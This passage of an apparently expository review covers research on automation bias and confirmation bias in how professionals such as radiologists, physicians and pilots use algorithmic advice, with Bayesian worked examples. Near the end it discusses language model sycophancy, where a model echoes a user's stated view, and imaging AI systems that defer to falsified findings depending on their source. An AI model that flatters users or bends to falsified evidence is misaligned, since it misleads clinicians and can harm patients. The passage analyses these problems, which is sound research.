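Across all three sources (the survey, the judge and the algorithm), 79% of respondents gave the advice less than half the weight. Kennedy and colleagues found that 72% did so in a similar experiment with the general public. Respondents gave the judge about 12% more weight than the survey, and the algorithm 6% more weight than the judge. A simpler measure is the distance between the final forecast and the advice. By that measure, forecasts were only about 1 point closer to the algorithm's advice than to the judge's, and the difference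 was not significant.

These professionals preferred their own judgement to anyone else's, but they did not distrust the algorithm more than they distrusted other people. The Dutch civil servants, by contrast, followed an algorithm less than they followed a human expert. The difference might come from the task, the country or the scandal, but the two experiments cannot show which.

In the other two experiments, respondents saw the advice from the start and made a single decision. In one, they said how likely they would be to issue a search warrant when a source had identified a robbery suspect with 75% confidence. Support for the warrant was about 5% higher when the source was a facial recognition program or an eyewitness than when it was an anonymous informant. In the other, a source recommended two years in prison for a drug offence with a guideline range of 5 to 15 years. Respondents stayed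 closer to this recommendation when it came from a prosecutor or a probation officer than when it came from an algorithm or a judge.

The prosecutor's influence conflicts with the idea that agreement drives acceptance. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that a call for leniency may be more persuasive when it comes from someone expected to want a harsh sentence. If so, the advice persuaded people partly because it was surprising.

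The study also shows that stated trust can be a poor predictor of behaviour. One respondent distrusted the algorithm because "I have no idea what it’s calculating", yet gave its advice slightly more weight than average. Another wrote that algorithms are not very reliable for human behaviour, then changed every forecast to match the algorithm's. A third called algorithms good but gave this one no weight. These cases are hand-picked, but they suggest that trust ratings are not a reliable substitute for measuring what people decide.

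The experiments do not test the effect of agreement. The researchers varied who gave the advice but did not control how far it was from each respondent's own forecast. Their measure is also undefined when the forecast and the advice are identical, because the formula then divides by zero. The data contain every initial forecast, so they could still show whether respondents gave less weight to advice that was further from their own estimate. That pattern would be consistent with confirmation bias, but also with a sensible suspicion of extreme numbers.

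### From trust to decisions

Agreement raised trust or acceptance in the studies of police officers and psychologists, and it raised confidence in self-diagnosis. The evidence on professionals' final decisions is less consistent. The teacher experiment with professionals found the reverse of selective adherence. The hiring experiment found one weak correlation between attitudes and how far people changed the scores. The experiments with American lawyers and police officers measured decisions carefully but did not vary agreement.

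A field experiment at a selective American college suggests that algorithmic scores can have little influence on experts. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), with a sample of 19,545, studied admissions officers who reviewed real applications alongside a predictive score. The researchers randomly chose which of two similarly accurate models supplied each score. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission on average, even when the models disagreed substantially. The officers' prior judgement could explain this, but so could the full application file or the college's rules. Some officers may also have used the score only when it suited them, even though the average effect was near zero.

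Other professionals do follow advice, including bad advice. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of 68 health professionals, mostly nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones. Yet they accepted half of the incorrect ones and rejected about one in six of the correct ones. Trust ratings alone would have made the participants look like competent judges of the tool.

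*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* compared experienced and inexperienced clinicians diagnosing autism with a decision-support tool. Their accuracy was 62.5% when the tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. These figures don't distinguish clinicians who gave up a correct diagnosis from those who would have been wrong anyway. To separate the two groups, a study would also have to record each clinician's unaided diagnosis.

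## Evidence that wrong advice overturns correct expert judgement

Researchers who study automation bias think that wrong advice often leads experts to give wrong answers when they would otherwise have been correct. Their main evidence is that trained people do far worse when the tool is wrong than when it is right, sometimes by more than fifty percentage points. A few of their studies also measure how well people do without a tool.

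### Why someone might defer to a tool

The simplest explanation is that relying on the tool saves effort. To grade a mammogram alone, a radiologist has to search the whole image, compare what she finds with cases she remembers and choose a category. If a tool has already suggested a category, she can still do all of that and then compare answers, or she can glance at the image to see whether the suggestion looks plausible. The glance is much quicker and, with a reliable tool, nearly always leads to the same result, but it fails when a suggestion looks plausible and is wrong. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, connect this habit with the "cognitive miser" hypothesis that people tend to minimize mental effort. Skitka and her colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, suggest that automated cues discourage people from looking for other information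 and from processing all the information they have.

Another explanation is that people believe the software is more accurate than they are. A radiologist with this belief may study an image carefully, see nothing suspicious, and still defer to the software because she assumes it has detected something she cannot see. This deference may not be specific to machines. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. Their diagnostic accuracy suffered to a similar extent in both cases.

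The remaining explanation is attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency arises when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A pilot who is steering by hand and answering the radio has to neglect something, and the obvious choice is the instrument with an automatic monitor. While the monitor works, this causes no problems, so the pilot has no reason to check the instrument more often and is not watching it when the monitor fails silently. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not overcome it.

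These explanations lead to different predictions. If people are saving effort or dividing their attention, they should catch more errors when checking is easy and they have nothing else to do. If they believe the tool knows better, showing them the contrary evidence will help much less.

### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

In Skitka's experiment, eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Skitka had told the students with the aid that it could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were, but they still followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and nearly a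 quarter followed all six.

On average, the students thought about 82% of the aid's instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%. Belief in the machine's superiority is therefore an unlikely cause, and saved effort or divided attention is a more likely one. But the students with the aid found the task just as difficult as the others did and were no better at tracking the target, so any effort they saved had no visible benefit elsewhere.

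Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that the results should set off alarm bells about cockpit design. Yet students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events against 83.68 for the others. The aid added about eleven correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and cost about six on the twelve it got wrong. At those rates, it would have stopped being useful once it was wrong about one time in five. (This is a rough calculation, and students would probably have relied less on an aid that failed so often.)

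The experiment by Mosier and colleagues is stronger evidence about experts because it tested professional pilots rather than students. The pilots also made omission and commission errors in simulated flights. Making some of them more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. In a later analysis, however, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. This may only mean that careful pilots both check more and feel more responsible.

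Mosier and colleagues report that, when explaining their decisions, the pilots also tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had never appeared. Pilots flying in crews of two had similar false memories after a bogus engine-fire warning. One interpretation is that automation bias led the pilots to believe the warning, and confirmation bias then led them to find support for it in their memories. Alternatively, the false memories might have formed afterwards, when the pilots had to justify what they had done.

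The automation in these experiments gave simple prompts. Students and pilots could often detect a wrong prompt by checking another instrument, but radiologists have no instrument that shows the right answer.

### Radiologists and a simulated AI

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists each graded 50 mammograms. They used BI-RADS, the standard categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks, which guide whether a woman returns to routine screening or has further tests. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

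| Radiologists' experience | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

These differences are several times larger than the standard deviations within each group, which ranged from about 4 to 14 points. Inexperienced radiologists were also more inclined to follow a suggestion that was too high, averaging 4.0 on the study's measure of this bias, against 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. A category that is too high can lead to needless tests, while one that is too low can lead to a missed cancer.

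Even after a correct suggestion, the radiologists gave a different answer about one time in five, so they were not simply copying the tool. Combining the two columns for the last 40 mammograms gives an accuracy of roughly 62% for the inexperienced group and 71% for the very experienced one. Accepting every suggestion would have scored 70%. The inexperienced radiologists did worse than this because they adopted most of the tool's errors and still rejected a fair number of its correct answers.

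The ten correct suggestions at the start make the radiologists' deference easier to defend. Suppose a radiologist initially considers every accuracy rate from 0 to 100% equally likely for the tool. After seeing ten correct suggestions, she should put the chance that the next one is right at 11 in 12, or about 92%. This assumes she knows the ten were correct, which she can confirm only through her own reading or later feedback. If she would grade about 80% of mammograms correctly herself, deferring looks sensible. The radiologists had no way of knowing that the tool's accuracy would then drop to 70%.

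The experiment therefore measures how a tool influences radiologists when it starts to fail after they have come to trust it. This is a realistic danger, because a hospital would normally adopt a tool only after it had performed well. But as Sánchez points out, 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers. Rarer errors would mislead radiologists less often, but each one might be harder to catch if the radiologists expected none.

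Dratsch and colleagues simulated the AI tool, so they could choose which mammograms received wrong suggestions. Real software may err in a different pattern. If it fails mostly on images that radiologists also find difficult, it will have fewer correct judgements to overturn, and radiologists and the software will more often make the same mistakes. If its errors are obviously wrong to radiologists, they should catch more of them than they did in this study.

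### How much of the error was there already

Dratsch and colleagues did not measure how the radiologists performed without the AI, a limitation they acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *New Study AI Bias and Mammography Assessment*. Some of the errors may therefore have been false confirmations, in which the AI agreed with a radiologist's own mistake instead of overturning a correct judgement.

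The objection applies to much of the research on automation bias, but it has limits. Very experienced radiologists were right 45.5% of the time after a wrong suggestion. If they would have been right 75% of the time on the same images alone, the wrong suggestions reduced their correct answers by about 30 in every 100. If they would have been right only 55% of the time, the reduction was about 10. Inexperienced radiologists were right 19.8% of the time after a wrong suggestion, which is about what someone would score by choosing at random among five categories. Unless they could do no better than guess on their own, the wrong suggestions must have reduced their correct answers too. Some of the added errors may have been small shifts between neighbouring categories on borderline images, which count the same as a missed tumour.

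An eye-tracking study largely avoids the objection. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service breast-screening programme examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Sánchez reports that on the cases the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Because the same people read the same cases both ways, their ordinary mistakes cannot explain the difference. The cancers they missed only with the AI were omission errors.

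Readers fixated less often and looked for less time when the AI had missed the cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. This fits reduced attention better than a careful look followed by deference to the AI. However, the study was small and the researchers deliberately used many cases with AI errors, so Sánchez treats the result as a sign of a possible problem, not as a reliable estimate of the effect's size.

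*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a larger simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, which also measured diagnostic accuracy without AI. Wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below that baseline. Correct ones reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as likely. This presumably refers to the odds, because a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold.

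Comparing experts' accuracy with a baseline shows only the net loss. Wrong advice may occasionally prompt experts to look again and correct their own mistakes, in which case the fall in accuracy understates the number of correct judgements overturned. Researchers can count the reversals directly if they have pathologists commit to an estimate before seeing the advice.

Wrong automated advice also affects patients outside the laboratory. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs for it. Clinicians caught the mistake in the remaining three-quarters of cases, so they did much better than the radiologists in the mammogram experiment. However, the figures don't show how many of those who accepted the diagnosis would have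 read the trace correctly by themselves.

### Physicians with a language model's advice

A language model such as ChatGPT gives its diagnosis in fluent prose, often with reasons, which may make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial of how ChatGPT's advice influenced 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical sources.

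Half of the physicians had access to the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from then scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

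These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors did no harm in those cases, the loss in the other three was about 28 points on the main score. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those people, their loss was about 40 points. Both figures are rough, because a physician who noticed one error might also have stopped trusting the sound advice and lost points on those cases.

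Because participants were randomly assigned, the planted errors probably caused the lower scores. But the comparison group received good advice rather than none, so the result is only partial evidence that wrong advice overturned correct judgements. Some of the 14-point difference may have arisen because the second group lacked good advice, rather than because it abandoned correct judgements.

In another randomized trial, which Sánchez reviews, fifty physicians worked through complex cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. If sound advice added as little in Pakistan, the wrong advice caused most of the 14-point difference there. But GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the fifty physicians left most of its help unused. Qazi and colleagues offered recommendations for each case, which may have been easier to use well.

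The errors had an effect even though the physicians had taken the 20-hour course. Sánchez notes that the trial had no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the effect.

### A wrong label and sixty patients

The physicians in Pakistan could check a suggested diagnosis against what they knew. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) used a new drug for an invented disease, so physicians could check the AI only against the outcomes they saw. In two online experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians, an AI system classified sixty fictitious patients as either highly or "lowly" sensitive to the drug. The physicians chose whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

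In both experiments, recovery rates were the same whatever a patient's classification. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating was 50. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled "lowly" sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% |
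| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Experiment 2: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The differences between labels were fairly large, at about 0.9 standard deviations for treatment and 0.7 for the ratings. Vinas and colleagues conclude that physicians trusted the AI's classification and struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted it. In the first experiment, physicians who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more closely.

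The physicians' own choices made the evidence harder to interpret than this conclusion suggests. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30. A physician who compared recoveries between the two groups would think the AI had been right. To detect the error, she would have to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, and the average physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

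The physicians had a fairer test of the drug in the "lowly sensitive" group, where they treated about 17 patients and left 13 untreated. Their average rating for that group was 51, almost exactly correct. Their errors were mostly about the patients they had rarely left untreated. Vinas and colleagues suggest that automation bias may have led the physicians to accept the label, and that confirmation bias may then have led them to use the drug where they expected it to work. They also suggest that people generally tend to see a causal link when a treatment and recovery are both common.

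The physicians' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse. On average, they left about 19 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated, and most of those patients recovered anyway, but the physicians still gave the drug an average rating of 47 for that group.

Both experiments show that a wrong label can keep professionals from forming a correct judgement. They don't show a tool overturning one, because nobody had a prior judgement about an invented disease. The physicians had no information about how well the AI had been tested, and Vinas and colleagues think the physicians probably assumed it had been validated.

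### Two children's cases

In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, 21 clinicians, about half of whom had finished their medical training, each reviewed the records of four real children, two with an AI tool and two without. The tool underlined sentences that matched the diagnostic criteria for autism and suggested a conclusion based on how many it had found. The clinicians were right in 66.7% of decisions without the tool, about as often as after a correct suggestion (62.5%) and much more often than after a wrong one (40.0%).

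The 40.0% comes from only ten decisions about two children, and the overall difference between right and wrong suggestions was not significant. For one child, called River in the study, clinicians were right in two of six decisions with the tool and three of six without it. River's case may have been hard, although the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that River had autism, which should have made it easy.

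Clinicians still in training got all four of their decisions wrong when the tool was wrong, and 11 of 16 right when it was right. Those who had finished training got four of six right when the tool was wrong, and nine of 16 right when it was right. This difference in pattern was significant (p = .031), but the test treated the decisions as independent even though each clinician made two of them with the tool. The result is consistent with the mammogram results, where experience reduced the harm from wrong suggestions. The clinicians were no less confident when the tool was wrong, averaging 1.40 on a scale from 0 to 2, than when it was right, averaging 1.31.

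### Errors in the wider record

Romeo and Conti's review covers 35 peer-reviewed experiments from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. They conclude that too much trust and too little attention only partly explain automation bias. Professional expertise, familiarity with AI and the difficulty of checking an answer also affect how much people rely on a tool. People who put more effort into checking a tool's recommendations were less likely to accept wrong ones. Romeo and Conti also think confirmation bias contributes, because users may rely too much on a model that reinforces their views.

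Romeo and Conti's review cannot show how common automation bias is, because it included only studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance. Research on other questions in which professionals happened to resist bad advice would not have qualified. The review's five research questions also do not cover how much accuracy people lose when they use AI compared with working alone.

Most experiments in this field also use far more wrong advice than professionals would normally meet. A Swedish trial of breast screening, which Sánchez reviews, tested a working system with real patients. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading.

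If those radiologists had been overlooking many cancers that the AI left unmarked, more cancers should have been diagnosed between screening rounds. The rate of these cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading, a difference well within the range of chance. These are net results, so some radiologists may still have missed unmarked cancers they would have found alone, while the AI helped others find cancers they would have missed.

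## When it is reasonable to trust advice because it agrees

Suppose a doctor asks a colleague she has never met about a patient she knows well. She will think better of his judgement if his opinion fits what she knows than if it doesn't. Few people would call this a bias, because she is using her knowledge of the patient to judge a colleague she knows nothing about.

The same reasoning applies to a decision-support tool of unknown quality. An expert who is right more often than not will agree with a good tool more often than with a bad one, so agreement is some evidence that the tool is good. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) uses this principle in an economic model of the news. The reader in the model is Bayesian, which means she revises her beliefs by the rules of probability. If she is unsure how good a newspaper is, she rates it more highly when its reports match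 her expectations.

This third view changes how to read older evidence of confirmation bias. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, tested advanced graduate students in the sciences and practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. Both groups rated research reports as better when the findings agreed with their beliefs, and among the students the effect depended on how strongly they held the belief. These ratings may be reasonable even though they look like bias, because a scientist with good grounds for a belief also has grounds to suspect a flaw in a study that contradicts it. Her suspicion is easiest to defend when she cannot inspect the study's method. A professional is in roughly the same position when an AI tool gives an answer without showing how it was reached.

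### A worked example

An expert is 70% sure that the answer is A rather than B. She has a new tool that is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right 50% of the time). Assume for now that the tool's mistakes are independent of hers.

In 200 such cases, half would have a good tool and half a useless one, and A would be the right answer in 70 of each hundred. The good tool would recommend A in 66 cases (63 correctly and 3 wrongly), and the useless tool would recommend it in 50 (35 correctly and 15 wrongly). Of these 116 recommendations of A, 66 (57%) would come from the good tool, and 98 (84.5%) would be right. Of the 84 recommendations of B, 34 (40%) would come from the good tool, and A would be the right answer in 42 (50%).

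| | Chance that the tool is good | Belief in A | Chance that this recommendation is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | 50% | 70% | |
| The tool recommends A | 57% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| The tool recommends B | 40% | 50% | 50% |

The expert should therefore trust the tool more after it agrees with her. Her rating of the tool should be about 16 percentage points higher when it agrees than when it disagrees, and her rating of the particular recommendation should be more than 34 points higher. A questionnaire that mixes questions about the tool with questions about the recommendation, as the one in the police experiment did, will show a sizeable trust gap even among people who reason perfectly.

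If the tool recommends B, she should drop from 70% to 50%. She would be wrong to ignore the tool on the grounds that any tool that gets this wrong must be useless, because there is still a 40% chance that it is good. Agreement multiplies her odds on A by 7/3 and disagreement divides them by the same number, so the two are equally strong evidence. In percentage points, disagreement should move her further, by 20 points against 14.5, because she started above 50%.

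A subtler mistake is to count the agreement twice. The expert sees that the tool agrees with her, raises her estimate of the chance that it is good to 57%, and then uses that new estimate to weigh the same advice. She should use it only for later cases. A tool with a 57% chance of being good has an expected accuracy of about 73%, and updating with that figure takes her to 86% instead of 84.5%. If the tool disagrees, the same procedure takes her to 54% instead of 50%. Both errors favour her original opinion. They are small after a single recommendation, and she may not notice them because each step looks sensible.

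### Learning about a tool without learning who was right

Over many cases, an expert can learn a lot about a tool from its agreement with her, even if nobody tells her the right answers, because she can check it against her own judgement. If she is 70% sure each time and the tool agrees with her ten times in a row, the chance that it is good rises from 50% to 94%.

An answer key has to be accurate, though, or she has to know how inaccurate it is. Suppose the expert is right 70% of the time but feels 95% sure in every case. A good tool will still disagree with her in about 34 cases out of 100, which looks like a terrible record to someone who thinks she is nearly always right. If she then applies the rules of probability correctly, after 100 cases she will put the chance that the tool is good at about one in 1,800. An equally skilled expert who knew that she was right only 70% of the time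 would put it above 99%. (Both figures come from extending the worked example, with 66 agreements and 34 disagreements.) The overconfident expert reasons correctly from the tool's advice, but overestimating her own accuracy is enough to make her reject a tool that beats her by 20 percentage points.

Feedback solves this problem because once the expert learns the right answer, she can judge the tool by whether it was right instead of whether it agreed with her. Similarly, in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, slanted reporting is less severe when readers get independent evidence of what really happened. Agreement also matters less when the tool has a well-established record. If the expert in the example had already been 95% sure that the tool was good, one agreement would have taken her to 96% and one disagreement to 93%. A large trust gap is therefore reasonable for a new tool but much harder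 to defend for one the expert has used, with feedback, for years.

### When agreement is worth less

Trusting advice because it agrees assumes that the tool reaches its answer independently of the expert, so that it is no more likely to be wrong when she is. In practice this assumption often fails. A tool trained on the profession's past decisions will tend to repeat the profession's mistakes. A language model may also adapt its answer to the opinion its user has just stated, which is known as sycophancy.

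Suppose the expert uses a tool that she knows is right 90% of the time. In 100 cases, she is wrong in 30 and the tool is wrong in 10. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 3. But if the tool has learned from people like her, 9 of its 10 mistakes might fall among her 30. It would be just as accurate, but its agreement should reassure her less. They would agree in 78 cases and both be wrong in 9 of those, so when they agree she should be 88% sure instead of 95%.

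She should also take this tool's disagreement more seriously than an independent tool's. She is right in only one of the 22 cases where she and the tool disagree. A tool that usually makes the same mistakes she does is probably right when it disagrees with her.

Sycophancy produces a similar pattern. Suppose the expert has told a language model that she favours A. She thinks it equally likely that the model is a good tool that forms its own answer and is right 90% of the time, or an echo that always repeats her opinion. If the model agrees, her belief in A should rise only to 80%. Her belief that the model is a good tool should fall from 50% to 40%, because an echo always agrees while a good tool agrees only two times in three. If the model disagrees, she knows that it is not an echo, and her belief in A should fall to 21%.

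| What the expert is using | Belief in A after agreement | Belief in A after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate tool, unrelated mistakes | 95% | 21% |
| 90% accurate tool, 9 of its 10 mistakes shared with her | 88% | 5% |
| Good tool or echo, equally likely | 80% | 21% |
| Certain echo | 70% | Never happens |

If the tool only repeats what she told it, its agreement should leave her confidence at exactly 70%. From the first row to the last, agreement loses its value as evidence, while disagreement remains at least as strong. An expert who suspects that the tool shares her mistakes or flatters her should therefore pay most attention when it contradicts her, which is the opposite of what confirmation bias encourages.

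Users may encourage tools to flatter them. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, newspapers slant their reports towards what customers already believe because customers take agreement as a sign of quality, and the slant can leave everyone in the market worse off. Gentzkow says in Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* that "consumers' prior beliefs play a large role in what media firms want to say". A company that uses professionals' ratings to improve its decision-support tools would be under the same pressure. Even if each professional judged a tool sensibly, it would still earn higher ratings by telling professionals what they already think.

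Users can exert this kind of influence on professional tools less obviously, through the evidence they supply. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a pilot audit of AI systems that read medical images. Each system stated a position, then had to defend or revise it when given falsified findings. Unlike the human readers in earlier research, the AI systems responded differently to wrong advice depending on its supposed source. Its authors caution that they varied the source less cleanly than the earlier researchers had. If a system yields more readily to some sources than to others, its final agreement with a doctor may partly depend on who the doctor is. A pilot can't show how often that happens on a ward, or how much it reduces accuracy.

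### Radiologists against a Bayesian benchmark

To judge whether an expert gave advice too much or too little weight, we need to know how much it deserved. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, worked this out for 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients at Stanford and used a slider to estimate how likely each condition was. They saw the X-rays alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI tool's probability estimates, or with both. The tool had been trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image.

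Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues averaged the opinions of five experienced chest specialists and treated the result as correct. They recruited two groups of radiologists to assess the same patients with and without the tool. One group waited at least two weeks between assessments, and the other assessed all the patients without the tool first.

By the specialists' standard, the tool was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists had it, their estimates moved about 18% of the way toward the tool's but were no more accurate on average, whereas clinical history reduced their errors by 4%.

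The average combines gains and losses that cancel out. The tool improved radiologists' performance when it predicted that a condition was very unlikely, and worsened it when its prediction was uncertain. It also improved the performance of radiologists who had been unsure, and worsened that of radiologists who had been confident that the condition was absent. A Bayesian who understood the tool would not, on average, do worse with it in any of these cases, because she could ignore uninformative predictions.

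Agarwal and colleagues traced the losses to two errors, using this model:

log-odds after the advice = b × evidence from the tool + d × log-odds before the advice

The "evidence from the tool" is the logarithm of Nickerson's likelihood ratio. For a Bayesian who allows for any overlap between her own evidence and the tool's, b and d both equal 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the tool and 0.88 for their own view. At a weight of 0.26, a prediction that should multiply the odds of disease by nine multiplies them by only about 1.8.

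The other error concerned shared information. The radiologist and the tool look at the same X-ray, so part of what the tool reports is something she has already taken into account. The model that best fitted the data was one in which radiologists treated the tool's prediction as entirely separate evidence. (In a version that allows for the overlap, the weight on the tool is 0.53, still well below the weight on their own view, but that version fits much worse.)

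Treating shared evidence as new can even push someone's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a condition affects 15% of patients, a radiologist puts the chance at 40% for this one because of a shadow on the lung, and the tool puts it at 30%. Since 30% is double the usual rate, the tool appears to support her, and if she treats its estimate as independent evidence, she will raise her own. With the weights above, she would raise it to about 47%. But the tool was responding only to the same shadow, and less strongly than she did, so she may well need to lower her estimate. The real radiologists behaved similarly. When the tool gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they reported higher probabilities with it than without it, where a Bayesian would have reported lower ones.

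In 22.5% of the readings, ignoring the overlap would have led the radiologist to adjust in the wrong direction, and having the tool increased the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, a radiologist who ignored the overlap would still have adjusted in the right direction without adjusting too far, and the tool reduced the average error by 0.095. In the remaining half, the tool could have helped or hurt, and the results were slightly worse with it. This pattern strongly supports the explanation, because neither a Bayesian nor someone who merely underweights the tool would do worse with it in the first group.

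Agarwal and colleagues call the underweighting they found "automation neglect" and use "automation bias" only for the opposite, giving the tool more weight than one's own view. This is narrower than the term's usual meaning. The radiologists took about 4% longer with the tool than without it, which suggests that they kept checking. But the tool supplied probabilities, which are harder to copy than a finished diagnosis, and even a radiologist who wanted to save effort would have had to turn them into a decision.

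Underweighting also differs from confirmation bias, because the model applies the same weight of 0.26 to evidence whether it supports or contradicts the radiologist.

### What if nobody knows how good the tool is?

A radiologist could defend giving the tool little weight by saying that she didn't know how good it was. Agarwal and colleagues leave this possibility open, because they measured how far radiologists were from someone with correct beliefs about the tool, and that gap could come from poor reasoning or from mistaken beliefs about the tool. But the defense is not strong here, because the radiologists had read about the tool's performance and seen its output for fifty example patients, and only 16% said afterwards that they thought it inaccurate.

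In other studies the objection is more serious. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, point out that if a person may believe anything about how a tool produces its recommendations, there is no single correct response to them. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here the way the tool's recommendations depend on the truth.) Someone who goes from 70% to 72% confident after advice and someone who goes from 70% to 99% may both be reasoning correctly from different beliefs about the tool. The only firm rule is that a person who is completely certain should stay certain. To call a less certain person's response biased, a researcher has to say what that person should have believed about the tool.

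Kovach and colleagues ran an experiment with 377 Americans who were not experts. In each of 160 rounds, participants saw a photograph of a face and gave the probability that the person was over 21. An AI assistant then told them that the person was "more likely" over or under 21, and they could revise their answer. Participants were paid for accuracy, and about half had received detailed figures on how often the AI was right. The AI was right 76% of the time, while participants' first answers were right 61% of the time.

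These participants did nearly the opposite of what confirmation bias predicts. They hardly shifted their judgments when they were already fairly sure and the AI agreed. They shifted them most when they had been very sure and the AI contradicted them.

| First belief | After agreement: Bayesian | After agreement: fitted model | After disagreement: Bayesian | After disagreement: fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
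| 60% | 83% | 60% | 32% | 54% |
| 90% | 97% | 90% | 74% | 68% |

The Bayesian figures in this table come from a rough calculation that treats the AI as an independent source, right 76% of the time whatever the person's age. The others come from the simplest model that Kovach and colleagues fitted to the data. In that model, people take "more likely over 21" as a claim that the probability of being over 21 is above 50%, and the opposite recommendation as a claim that it is below 50%. If they already think so, they learn nothing and keep their estimate. If they don't, they move a little over halfway towards 50%. This would explain why agreement had so little effect.

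Knowing the AI's accuracy did not change the pattern. Individual attitudes mattered more. Participants who thought the AI was accurate gave its advice more weight, and those who were confident in their own first answers gave it less, which is sensible only if their confidence is justified.

Professionals may respond similarly. When Kovach and colleagues re-analysed the radiologists' data, they found suggestive evidence that the tool's confident predictions changed radiologists' assessments most when those predictions contradicted a firm opinion. Part of this effect is arithmetic, because a radiologist who puts a probability at 95% can raise it by only 5 points but can lower it by as many as 95. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts listen mainly to advice that confirms what they already think.

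### Confidence that rises while the judgement stays the same

Other experiments do find that agreement makes people more confident. In *What's the Difference?*, the study of self-diagnosis, participants' confidence rose by 0.96 points on a seven-point scale when the AI agreed with them and fell by only 0.09 points when it disagreed. The paper interprets this imbalance as a sign of confirmation bias, since someone equally open to both should lose about as much confidence from disagreement as they gain from agreement.

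The figure of 0.09 understates how much the disagreement affected people, because it averages two groups whose confidence changed in opposite directions. Participants who kept their diagnosis after the AI contradicted it became less confident, by 0.36 points. Those who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. A high final rating in the second group means that they had come to doubt their first answer, not that they had dismissed the advice.

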